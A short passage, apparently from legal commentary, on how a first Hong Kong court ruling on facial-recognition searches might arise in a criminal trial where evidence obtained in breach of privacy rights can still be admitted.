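The first ruling might instead come from a criminal trial in which the defendant objects to evidence from a face search. That would give the court a real search to examine, with a known suspect, place and duration. But Hong Kong judges can admit evidence obtained in breach of a constitutional right if the trial remains fair, so the defendant could win the privacy argument and still be convicted.
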